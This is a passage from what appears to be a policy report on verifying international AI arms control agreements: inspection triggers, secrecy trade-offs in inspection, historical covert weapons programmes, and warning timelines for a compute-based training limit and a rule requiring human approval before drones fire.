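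False alarms would do less harm if a visit did not amount to an accusation. Inspectors could visit the 11 flagged sites and 11 chosen at random without saying which were which. The random visits would also roughly double the chance of catching a violator that had learned to hide its heat, from 4.5 to about 9 per cent. Tucker similarly suggests that states could first use the chemical treaty's challenge inspections to clear up modest questions, such as whether a plant should have been declared.

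Published thresholds can also show a violator how to avoid routine inspection. The chemical treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but routine inspections follow lists of known agents and minimum quantities. Tucker warns that this gives a violator a strong incentive to develop unlisted agents. Most of the Soviet-designed novichok nerve agents were unlisted when he wrote, and states added novichoks only in 2019, after an attack with one in Salisbury, England.

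An AI treaty might likewise require a visit whenever a site had 10^25 unexplained operations. A state with twelve sites could run 9 × 10^24 at each and exceed the limit in the training rule without triggering a visit. Inspectors could counter this by adding up unexplained operations across the whole country. They could also let the chance of a visit rise gradually with the amount of unexplained computing, so that no amount would rule out a visit. Keeping the threshold secret would work too, but then an accused state could not check whether the inspectorate had applied it fairly.

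Removing the accuser also risks losing the best informants. As Baker and colleagues note, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than on its own. The treaty could let a state pass on a tip in confidence, to be weighed along with the other signs. Confidentiality would protect the state from retaliation but also make it easier to harass a rival with weak or invented tips, which is one good reason for an annual cap.

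A trigger also cannot force a state to admit inspectors. Suppose 70 per cent of violators and 10 per cent of innocent states would refuse a visit to a flagged site. A refusal would then raise the probability of a violation from 7 to about 36 per cent, so the state would still probably be innocent. Other governments would have to decide whether to punish it on that evidence, the political choice that the automatic trigger was meant to avoid.

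### Is political will the main obstacle?

Some writers conclude that better triggers would not solve the main problem. An article in the German IPG-Journal argues that AI arms control suffers more from a lack of political will and trust than from technical difficulty. It gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which in 2018 agreed to let British security officials examine its technology and set up a centre in Brussels to show its source code. Many European countries still rejected its 5G equipment. But the British checks also ran into technical difficulty. The board that oversaw them reported in 2019 that it could give only limited assurance, partly because of the quality of Huawei's software engineering.

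The history of arms control gives some support to the political view. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and finds that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. It counts 17 agreements with independent verification concluded in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Inspection technology did not get worse in the 2000s, so politics is the more likely explanation for the drop.

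The 40 per cent figure is weaker evidence. Wan and colleagues call leaving out inspections a political choice, but negotiators may also do so because inspections would not work or because nobody expects cheating. These reasons can be hard to separate. When the United States rejected a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, it said that the protocol would not catch cheats and that it would expose commercial and defence secrets.

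*Trust but Quantify*, from the same Uppsala event, scores the strength of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START scored 59 and the INF Treaty 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, although it covers weapons that could kill millions. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow each had the motive and the power to demand inspections of the other. Wan and colleagues chose the weights, favouring access and automatic triggers, but a gap that large would probably remain under other weights.

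A book reviewed for NDU Press in 2018 criticises the IAEA and the OPCW for not using special and challenge inspections more. The reviewer replies that such steps may go further than the member states want, a possibility that blaming the inspectorates overlooks.

Opponents of AI arms control see bad faith rather than a lack of will. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that China favours international limits on AI because it intends to cheat. No inspection could confirm this prediction before a treaty existed. If China does intend to cheat, a treaty with weak triggers would be worse for the United States than no treaty. Strong triggers would give China a way to show that the claim is wrong, if it is.

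Political will can also appear suddenly, so it helps to have the technique ready. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments responded by greatly strengthening safeguards. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends building an incomplete system for AI with the legal authority to expand. For the training rule, states could begin with automatic triggers at declared data centres, where inspectors would already visit regularly and a false alarm would cause the least offence.

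## What inspectors can tell apart and what inspection gives away

Even a government that wants an agreement has to consider what a rival's inspectors will learn while checking compliance. Which stages inspectors should target therefore depends partly on where they can tell forbidden work from permitted work without exposing more secrets than states will accept.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle to limiting arms is that inspections which could rule out cheating would also reveal where a state is weak. Two rivals could agree on the outcome an arms race would produce and save the cost of running it. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they fail to agree, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

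In their model, state A monitors and state B might arm. The two divide some disputed benefits, worth 1 in each period, over an endless series of periods:

1. A either proposes a division or starts a conflict, which may be a war or an arms race.
2. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer.
3. If B accepts, it may secretly try to arm. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*.
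4. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability *t*, which is higher when B has admitted inspectors.

A deal has to pass two tests. The transparency test asks whether B would lose by cheating. If the alternative to a deal is conflict, it requires

*δ*(*λ* + *t*(1 − *λ*))*S* ≥ *δλ*(B armed − B open) − *k*

*δ* is the value of a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now, and *S* is the value that conflict would destroy, which A can use to reward B for complying. "B armed" is what B would get from a conflict after arming, and "B open" is what B would get from a conflict if it were unarmed and had admitted inspectors. The left side is the reward B risks losing, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. The right side is B's expected gain from trying to arm.

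The security test asks whether A would exploit what its inspectors learn:

1 + *δ*(A open) + *δ*(*λ*(B armed) + (1 − *λ*)(B closed)) − *k* ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

The left side is the sum of this period's benefits, what A could get next period by attacking a rival whose weaknesses it has seen, and what B could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming. The right side is the value of all present and future benefits. If the left side is larger, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal.

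More inspection helps state A detect violations by state B, but it also reveals more about B, which hurts B's security. A workable level of monitoring exists only if B can safely allow as much inspection as A needs.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the benefits are worth 10 in total (*δ* = 0.9), an attempt to arm costs 0.1, and one attempt in five succeeds. If B were unarmed and had kept inspectors out, conflict would give A 5 and B 3, wasting 2. Arming would raise B's payoff from conflict to 9.5. A's satellites alone detect 20 per cent of failed attempts. The result depends on how much each improvement in detection helps A in a conflict at B's expense.

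| Value that shifts from B to A per 10 points of detection | Least detection A needs | Most B can allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 100% | Deal |
| 0.15 | 56% | 74% | Deal |
| 0.3 | 67% | 47% | No deal |

In the last row, the two states waste a fifth of what they are competing for, although both would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman prove that when inspection gives nothing away, as in the first row, some level of monitoring always supports a deal, however tempting the weapon is.

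Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm. The model also makes two assumptions that don't suit AI well. The first is that monitoring never produces a false alarm. The second is that both states know all the payoffs, and the only unknown is whether B is secretly arming.

### Iraq, the British Admiralty and the INF Treaty

Iraq shows what can happen when one side misjudges the other's fears. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have revealed how to reach him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at his palaces and at this office's sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe that full inspections would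 have prevented the war. That is hard to know, because the searches of 2002–03 found no weapons and still did little to change minds in London.

States may also refuse inspections to hide weakness. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. An army whose drones fail under jamming would have the same reason to keep inspectors away from its trials.

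In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty replaced them with narrower inspections, including monitoring at a gate in Votkinsk, where a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing technical details of a permitted one.

Secrecy clearly mattered in all these cases, but it is harder to show that it was decisive. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that two rivals must be open to a deal in principle before the problem of sharing information safely arises.

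### Distinguishability and integration

How much a state must reveal to inspectors depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe technologies by two properties. One is distinguishability, which they judge from a technology's physical features, how engineers develop it, how armies deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. When military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, inspectors need closer access.

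The other property is integration, or how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Nuclear weapons and reactors have few uses and are usually separate from other military and civilian activities, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks. Many military units and industries use drones, so inspecting one kind may expose others. The same access therefore puts more of a country's secrets at risk when integration is high.

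To test the idea, Vaynman and Volpe compiled a list of weapons and weapon platforms from several catalogues and checked it against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This gave them 24 technologies, which became 29 cases because some changed character over time. For each one, they wrote a case study, scored both properties as high or low, and recorded any attempts at an agreement.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Cases | Outcome |
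|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2: long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology | Agreements on both |
| High | High | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Many agreements, monitored from outside or through restricted inspections |
| Low | Low | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, either narrow in scope or with intrusive inspections |
| Low | High | 5: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, later space technology | Almost none |

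Vaynman and Volpe call the last row a "dead zone". Drones entered it in 2006, when the United States issued its first commercial drone licence. That year, American agencies also turned the Predator, a military drone, into a civilian surveillance aircraft by removing its weapons and advanced sensors.

The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only five cases, and the same researchers scored the technologies and judged whether the outcomes fitted their theory. They don't claim that technology alone determines whether states reach an agreement.

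They are much more confident about AI, and expect attempts to control its military uses to face "insurmountable challenges". That forecast may be right, but none of their 29 cases tests it directly, because they left out components and enabling technologies, such as semiconductors, and they describe AI as an enabling technology.

Negotiators can also write rules that depend less on telling military AI from civilian AI. The training rule covers both civilian and military runs, so inspectors need only measure a run's size and check whether the state declared it, without knowing what the model is for. Integration remains a problem because the same chips may serve both a chatbot company and an intelligence agency.

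The weapon rule poses a different difficulty because inspectors must tell apart two versions of the same weapon, such as a drone that waits for approval and one that does not. Both are military, so even a perfect method of telling military drones from civilian ones would not help.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is a hard case for this theory because states banned a weapon in the dead zone anyway. The 1972 treaty prohibits developing or possessing biological weapons but provides no inspections to check compliance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, so inspectors would need close access to check its use. Negotiators left verification out partly because the Soviet Union would have found on-site inspections unacceptably intrusive, according to Vaynman and Volpe. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological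 weapons, which it considered of little military use, and assumed that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat, but the Soviets cheated on a large scale.

Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as moderate support for their theory because a ban that nobody can verify is a poor form of cooperation. This reading is reasonable, but a theory is hard to refute if both a failed negotiation and a signed treaty count as evidence for it.

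Chemical weapons are a more informative comparison. Vaynman and Volpe rate both technologies as hard to distinguish, isolated within armies, and widespread in civilian industry, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspections. By the 1990s, chemical companies were used to domestic regulation, and their technology was mature enough that inspectors would learn few valuable secrets. Biotechnology companies had much more to lose and strongly opposed inspections. War on the Rocks notes that disputes over biodefence and export controls also helped defeat the later attempt to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention.

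Like the biotechnology companies, frontier AI companies change their methods quickly, and within weeks a competitor could use what an inspector saw. If AI development slows and the main methods become common knowledge, these companies may have less to lose from inspections.

### The four stages compared

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the idea of distinguishability to the development of large general-purpose AI models. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, finds ambiguity at every step from inputs to deployment. Computing power is the most promising input to monitor, but the same chips can run climate models or war simulations. More general models are harder to classify because they are easier to convert to military use. A model that answers customers' questions, for example, could also analyse intelligence.

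The table below gives this report's judgement of the four stages, not Hickey's or Vaynman and Volpe's. "Distinguishability" here means how easily inspectors can tell forbidden work from permitted work, even when both are military.

| Stage | Rule | Distinguishability | Integration | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | Weapon | Low | Low | A jamming requirement fits lawful and forbidden drones; published papers contain few secrets |
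| Stated intent | Training | Low | Low | An announced model may need a run of any size, and the state may still declare it |
| Preparation | Weapon | Low | High | The engineers, footage and chips also serve rescue drones and other weapons |
| Preparation | Training | High for large sites | Medium | Power and cooling reveal a large cluster; a chip count reveals how much computing the state could mobilise |
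| Partly committed development | Weapon | Medium | Medium | A trial under jamming shows behaviour, but also how good the sensors are |
| Partly committed development | Training | High at declared sites | High | Inspectors can measure a run without knowing its purpose, but the cluster also does other secret work |
| Fielding | Weapon | Low from outside, higher with access to the release mechanism | High | The drones share barracks, radios and parts with other weapons |
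| Fielding | Training | Low | High | A finished model does not show how much computing produced it, and its weights are valuable secrets |

For the weapon rule, inspecting trials best combines useful evidence with limited exposure. A test range can be far from other forces, and the host chooses what else is there, so it can limit what inspectors see. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited the time and area of inspections for a similar reason. Inspecting drones in service would give clearer evidence of a breach, but would reveal more than most armies would accept.

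Inspectors checking the training rule would learn most during the training run. Whether states would accept inspection then depends on how much else the inspectors would see. A state can reduce the risk of revealing other work by training its largest models in a separate building, but it would then have to leave expensive chips idle between runs or keep moving other work in and out.

### Separating the signal from the secret

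Daley took up this problem in August 2026, in the War on the Rocks article on a US-Chinese training agreement. He argues that evidence of compliance must be separable from everything else the inspectors might learn, a requirement he calls filterability. The host must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promise to ignore other secrets. Daley regards it as conjecture that this would work against a determined state.

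The amount of data inspectors receive gives a rough idea of the risk of revealing secrets. A monthly yes-or-no answer can carry at most 12 bits of information a year, while an hourly power reading with 256 possible values can carry about 70,000. Those readings might show when a laboratory starts a run, how often the chips fail and how soon the run resumes.

Daley also warns that a state has to consider what a rival might infer from stored data with future AI systems. The rival could later combine figures that look harmless today with satellite images, job advertisements and records of chip deliveries to reconstruct a development schedule. Progress in AI would help inspectors find violations, but it could also make states less willing to share their data, because rivals would be able to learn more from it.

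Inspectors could reduce this danger by leaving the records with the host and taking only hashes. A hash can still reveal what a record contains if there are only a few possibilities, because an inspector can hash each one and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this. Deleting old data is a weaker safeguard, since nobody can prove that no copy exists.

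### Ways of revealing less

Managed access lets inspectors into a site while the host controls what they see. In a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty, a host may cover sensitive items and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. The limit on analysis is a good example of what Daley wants, because inspectors learn whether the host is complying and little else. But the host may also log off its computers, which hardly hinders chemical inspectors but would deprive AI inspectors of most of what they came to examine. An AI treaty would therefore need its own list of what a host may hide.

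Mittelsteadt's division of a drone into zones is managed access on a smaller scale. Even with the quarantined parts hidden, inspectors would see how the army sends an order to fire, and an enemy might use that knowledge to block or forge the order.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it. The host could load its logs into the enclave, and an agreed program would report only whether they showed a forbidden run. Commercial enclaves already exist, unlike most of the alternatives. However, researchers have extracted secret keys from them, including from Intel's in 2018, and a state would have physical access to the machine for years. China would also have to trust an enclave that an American company had probably designed.

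Zero-knowledge proofs, if they become fast enough, would reveal even less and would not depend on trusting a chip. But a proof would cover only the records the host supplied, so inspectors would still need power meters or network taps to find any work the host left out.

Jointly built equipment addresses two conflicting needs. Inspectors must know that a device's readings are accurate, and the host must know that the device reveals nothing else. The two sides could agree on a simple design and have the host build 20 copies. Inspectors would choose ten at random to take apart and use the others. If the host had tampered with three copies, the chance of inspectors missing all three would be about 10 per cent. With only one altered copy, the chance of missing it would be 50 per cent, so inspectors should not rely on a single device.

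A trusted third party could play the same role as such a device by seeing everything and reporting only whether the state had complied. Coe and Vaynman note that this would remove the trade-off in principle, but only if both sides believed the third party was impartial and would keep their secrets. The CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a state might doubt a third party's impartiality or discretion.

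Managed access is the most realistic of these methods for the weapon rule, because inspectors can apply it to a physical mechanism. The others work on records, so they suit the training rule better. None has yet protected a state's most valuable AI secrets from a hostile state with physical access.

### Military sites that stay closed

Civilian AI laws usually leave out the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention does not cover national defence. A verification regime that copied these exemptions would affect the two example rules very differently.

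Under the training rule, inspectors could still draw a limited conclusion by counting the chips that enter closed sites. This has a precedent in nuclear inspection, where a state may withdraw material from ordinary safeguards for a permitted military use, such as a submarine reactor, but must tell the IAEA how much it has withdrawn. If all of a country's closed sites together held only 2,000 chips like those in the earlier examples, a forbidden run would take almost four years. If inspectors trusted the chip count, they could rule out a faster run without entering the sites.

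An army that wanted to run the newest models for many users would probably need far more chips. With 100,000 chips in closed sites, a forbidden run would take 29 days, and counting chips would no longer rule out much. Inspectors could then say only that the country's open sites matched their declarations. Similarly, in states without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA reports on declared material but does not conclude that there is no undeclared material.

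A military exemption would leave almost nothing to inspect under the weapon rule, because the drones are all military. As a compromise, inspectors could choose serial numbers from a declared list and have the army bring those drones to a building outside the base, so that no inspector would have to enter a barracks. But the army could restore the approval step on the way unless a fixed circuit controlled the weapon's release. Inspectors would also miss any drone the army had left off the list.

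Like Lamberth and Scharre, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour, but they suggest it for when a technology is in the dead zone. Other states can verify such limits without access to bases, but they can respond to a violation only after it has caused damage.

Whether a refusal to admit inspectors suggests cheating depends on what the treaty requires. If every army may keep inspectors out, honest armies and cheats will both do so, and a refusal is almost no evidence of cheating (its likelihood ratio is about one). If the treaty requires managed access, a refusal counts against the state, as it would at a flagged site, but it would justify pressing for access rather than announcing a breach.

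## How much warning each stage gives

Pressing a state for access takes time, and a violator can use that time to finish the weapon. Inspectors can be right about a violation and still be too late. Under Nitze's test, detection is useful only if

warning time > time to confirm + time to decide + time to respond

Warning time is the time between detection and the military advantage. If a government needs one month to confirm a suspicion, two to choose a response and three for the response to take effect, it needs more than six months' warning. The timelines below all use these invented figures.

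Response times vary from days to years. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba eight days after an American aircraft photographed the Soviet missiles there. The response to the missile that broke the INF Treaty was much slower. The United States first accused Russia in 2014, which Baker notes was 26 years after the treaty entered into force, and did not leave the treaty until 2019. The time needed also depends on the kind of response. An army can disperse its troops in a day and buy jammers in a few months, but it would need years to build a matching fleet of drones.

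Confirmation can be slow even for a well-funded inspectorate. According to Baker, the IAEA ended its work for 2021 still evaluating whether there were undeclared nuclear activities in 60 of the 132 states that had given it wider access.

Some agreements might aim only to give warning. War on the Rocks presents its US-Chinese training agreement this way, since both states could keep developing AI as long as they declared large training runs. Such an agreement is weaker than a cap, though it would make surprises less damaging. A state that expects its lead to be permanent would have no reason to accept it.

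### The IAEA's timeliness goals

The IAEA has put numbers on the detection part of this condition. It estimates the conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn a given nuclear material into metal parts for a bomb. It then sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, and the goals come from the 2001 edition.

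| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The closer a material is to a bomb, the more often inspectors have to check it. A yearly check may be enough for natural uranium, because the state still has to enrich it or irradiate it in a reactor, whereas a state with plutonium metal only has to shape it.

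These goals leave little or no time to confirm a theft, decide what to do and respond before the parts are made. If inspectors discover a theft of plutonium metal at the one-month deadline, the state could have finished the parts three weeks earlier. Even with irradiated fuel, they might not detect the theft until the day the parts are ready.

The IAEA's conversion times are pessimistic. The agency assumes that the state has already built every plant it needs, practised with substitute materials, and assembled and tested the rest of the bomb. Few states would be that well prepared. The agency also leaves out the time needed to move the material and put the weapon together. Where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, it may give itself longer to detect a diversion, since the state would presumably have to build secret plants first. Some critics think the IAEA's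 detection goals are too long anyway, because modern equipment enriches uranium much faster than the equipment in use when the agency set them.

The inspections may still deter diversion. Baker finds that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. But inspecting declared sites on a timetable gives no warning about secret sites, which the older safeguards repeatedly missed.

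Nuclear monitors also considered warning when they chose which step to watch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) explains that final assembly of a weapon is hard to observe, so monitoring has long focused on the production of fissile material, which comes earlier and limits how many bombs a state can make. Monitoring large computing clusters could serve the same purpose for the training rule. The weapon rule has no obvious equivalent, because the last step is a software update and the steps before it are lawful.

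### How four secret programmes came to light

Past secret programmes give some idea of how long a determined state can hide one. The table uses the stages of the four-stage ladder, and its starting dates are approximate.

| Programme | Began | Came to light | Stage reached | Decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | 1973–74 | 1989 | Fielding: production plants and finished weapons | A defector |
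| Nuclear weapons, Iraq | Early 1980s | 1991 | Partly committed development: enrichment equipment and bomb design | Inspections after a lost war |
| Reactor near Deir ez-Zor, Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | Partly committed development: reactor nearly complete | Photographs from inside the building |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2007 or earlier | 2009 | Partly committed development: plant under construction | Western intelligence |

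Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed biological weapons under the cover of civilian pharmaceutical work. A clue came in 1979, when anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued about the cause for more than a decade. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its laboratories, defected to Britain.

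Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's rivals suspected that it wanted a nuclear bomb but badly underestimated its progress. Baker recounts that the secret work went on in buildings next to the ones the IAEA was inspecting, and that only the coalition's victory in the war exposed it. Saddam Hussein had invaded Kuwait for reasons unrelated to the programme, and without the war it might have remained secret until he had a weapon.

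Israel obtained the photographs of the Syrian reactor in early 2007 and bombed the building that September, before the reactor had operated. This interval is close to the six months assumed above, though few governments would choose that response. The IAEA did not conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor until 2011, so a government that waited for the inspectors' verdict would have been years too late.

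Fordow gave the most usable warning. The American, British and French leaders announced its existence in September 2009, days after Iran had written to the IAEA about it. Inspectors visited the next month and found no centrifuges installed. Iran began enriching uranium there in December 2011, 27 months after the announcement. The intelligence agencies that found the plant had been watching it for some time before the announcement.

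In the two cases where warning came early enough to act on, someone had found a large building before it was operating. None of the four programmes was first discovered through a routine inspection.

Four cases are too few to show how long secret programmes usually last, and these four are on the list only because somebody found them. If exposure came at random and took ten years on average, a list compiled 15 years after a group of programmes began would give an average of under six years, because 22 per cent of the programmes would still be secret and so missing from it. A list can also overstate the average, because a government may quietly abandon a programme after a warning that never becomes public.

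Nor do the cases show how often a given method works. A defector exposed Biopreparat, but nobody knows how many programmes had no defector.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few finished nuclear programmes remain unknown. A bomb deters enemies only if they know about it, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason is weaker for the weapon rule, because an army that has secretly removed the approval step from its drones has little reason to tell an enemy who is relying on jammers.

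Biopreparat shows that a very large programme can stay hidden for about 15 years in a police state. If it employed 20,000 people on average, they worked 300,000 person-years before a defection exposed it. That implies a chance of a decisive leak of about 0.0003 per cent per person per year, far below the 1 per cent used earlier to illustrate whistleblowing. The comparison is crude because many of those employees did not know what the work was for, but it suggests that inspectors should not count on a large staff to produce an informant quickly.

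### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

An open programme gives an upper limit on how much a rival could hope to see. One example is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), jet-powered drones that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its crewed fighters. The programme's existence was not secret, and officials had reasons to publicise it, including the need to persuade Congress to fund it.

| Stage | First public evidence | Date | Months since first statement |
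|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | Air Force secretary Frank Kendall describes uncrewed aircraft that accompany fighters | March 2022 | 0 |
| Stated intent | First substantial budget request, for fiscal 2024 | March 2023 | 12 |
| Preparation | Development contracts for General Atomics and Anduril | April 2024 | 25 |
| Partly committed development | Ground tests of Anduril's prototype | April 2025 | 37 |
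| Partly committed development | First flights of the two prototypes | August and October 2025 | 41 and 43 |
| Partly committed development | Production contracts | June 2026 | 51 |
| Partly committed development | First live missile shot | July 2026 | 52 |
| Fielding | None yet; more than 150 aircraft planned by the end of the decade | End of 2029, if the plan holds | 93 |

The dates of the ground tests and first flights come from AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports the production contracts, the plan for 150 aircraft and the long-term goal of roughly 1,000. Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article for investors, puts development spending at almost $1.91 billion between fiscal 2024 and the first request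 for money to buy the aircraft.

The programme was still in testing at the start of December 2026. In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* the first flight in which Shield AI's autonomy software controlled several of the aircraft in formation. By the end of November, General Atomics' prototype had also fired its first missile, an AIM-120, from an internal weapons bay, according to Rogoway (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. Singsit (2026) also covered that test in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

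In September, Singsit (2026) reported in *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* that the Air Force had taken delivery of one of the aircraft at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Defense Daily's *General Atomics Delivers FQ-42 CCA To Creech AFB For Flight Testing* makes clear that the aircraft went to test and evaluation units. An observer could easily have mistaken the delivery for fielding, since a satellite might have shown a new combat drone at an active base.

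Contracts can also come after the work they pay for has begun, so a rival that waits for one before responding may respond late. On the day General Atomics announced its production contract, the company's president said that manufacturing was already well under way.

A state hiding a similar programme would not have published speeches, budget requests or contracts, so the first evidence visible from outside might have been a prototype on the ground in month 37 or in the air in month 41. A rival would have lost more than three years of warning but still had over four years before 150 aircraft were in service. For a jet of this size, detecting flight tests alone could comfortably satisfy the warning condition. However, this is only one American programme, so others may take more or less time, and a small drone takes far less time than a jet.

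However, the four years apply to the aircraft, while the weapon rule applies to the software. In the July test, Anduril's software received the target data, and a human operator then authorised a shot at a digital target. The Air Force has said that a person will always decide whether to release a weapon. But it does not plan to choose its main supplier of autonomy software for these first aircraft until summer 2027, a year after ordering the airframes, and it may license software from any of six companies over six years. It also designed the system so that it can move software between aircraft. An observer who followed every step in the table would still not know what software the aircraft will run in 2030.

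### A timeline for the training rule

The timeline below is for a state that builds a secret site for 30,000 chips and carries out an undeclared run of 10^26 operations. The last column shows how much warning time a rival would have if it detected the project at the start of that step.

| Step | Months | Basis | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build or fit out the site | 0–12 | Assumed | 18 months |
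| Train the model | 12–15 | Calculated for 30,000 chips | 6 months |
| Adapt the model and put it into military use | 15–18 | Assumed | 3 months |
| Military advantage | From 18 | Assumed | None |

If a rival needs six months to respond, it has to detect the site before month 12, when training starts. A rival that finds the site halfway through the training run has only four and a half months left. Preparation is therefore the only stage that gives enough warning, even though inspectors can measure the training run more precisely than any other stage.

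The wording of the rule can shorten the warning further. If the rule forbids only an undeclared run above the limit, the state does not break it until the run passes 10^26 operations, around day 96 of training. If the state had to declare a run before starting it, the breach would come three months earlier. If it had to declare any site large enough for such a run before building it, the breach would come another year earlier, at the start of construction. Negotiators who want enough warning to act on need the duty to declare sites.

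Construction is also a good stage to monitor. Teague and colleagues conclude that the best way to detect a data centre on the seabed is to watch it being installed, for instance by monitoring the few companies that can make its pressure vessels. They add that a state would have to accept long delays to keep the project hidden. Those delays can give a rival more time to find it.

A site may go undetected even when there would be time to respond to it. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent a month, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of detection within the first year is 46 per cent. If exposure takes six years on average, roughly the time it took with the Syrian reactor, that chance is about 15 per cent. The true figure is unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods.

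### What happens when development speeds up

A state could shorten every step in that timeline, and it would save the most time by skipping construction. Scher and Thiergart expect violators to work covertly, perhaps by spreading a training run over many data centres. If those data centres already exist, the state avoids the year of building. Faster chips would shorten the training, and AI systems that write code and run tests could shorten the adaptation that follows.

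The response could also be faster. Suppose the treaty requires a host to cut the power to a suspect site, and that confirming the suspicion and shutting down the site take two months in total. The deadline would also change, because the shutdown would have to happen before training ends. After that, the host can copy the finished model to another machine. The table compares this with the six-month response and gives, in brackets, the chance of detection by the deadline if the monthly chance is 5 per cent. All its figures are assumptions except the three months of training.

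| Case | Build, train, adapt (months) | Deadline with a six-month response | Deadline with an agreed shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| New secret site | 12, 3, 3 | Month 12 (46%) | Month 13 (49%) |
| Faster chips and AI-assisted engineering | 6, 1, 2 | Month 3 (14%) | Month 5 (23%) |
| Chips already in place | 0, 3, 3 | The day training starts (0%) | Month 1 (5%) |
| Adapting an existing model | 0, 0, 1 | Five months before work starts | No large run to stop |

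With the slower response, halving the total time from 18 months to nine cuts the chance of useful detection by more than two-thirds. The government still needs six months to respond, so the period in which detection would help shrinks from 12 months to three.

An agreed shutdown helps somewhat when development is fast, but very little when it is slow. It would also be hard to apply to a secret site, because a government that has hidden a data centre is unlikely to switch it off when asked. The prospects are much better at declared sites, where continuous monitoring could reveal an undeclared run within days instead of leaving detection to chance. Inspectors could then have the power cut with most of the three months of training still to go.

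A state can avoid the training rule entirely by adapting an existing model. If it spends a month fitting a published or stolen model to a military task, it never carries out a forbidden run, so inspectors have no violation to detect. Better training methods also weaken the rule, because a state could get the same model from a smaller, lawful run that it never had to declare. Its rivals would then have no warning even if every inspection worked.

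### A timeline for the weapon rule

Developing the small jam-resistant drone takes longer than a training run, but its last step is far shorter. Every figure in this timeline is an assumption.

| Step | Time | Warning before the drones could attack without approval |
|---|---|---|
| The army publishes a requirement and asks for money | Months 0–6 | 36 months |
| Engineers collect footage and fly modified hobby drones | Months 6–18 | 30 months |
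| The army trains the software, holds trials and buys 20,000 drones | Months 18–36 | 18 months |
| The drones enter service with the approval step switched on | From month 36 | Hours |
| An update removes the approval step | Six hours, on any later date | None |

A rival that notices the project in its first three years has ample time to respond, but no violation has occurred yet. The rival has learned only that its neighbour will own drones that could be made to attack without approval. Once the violation begins, 20,000 drones are ready by the end of the day. Even if inspectors detected it immediately, the rival would not have six months to respond.

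Better monitoring would not fix the short warning that a software update gives. Even if a device reported every change immediately, the rival would have only the hours between the update and the attack.

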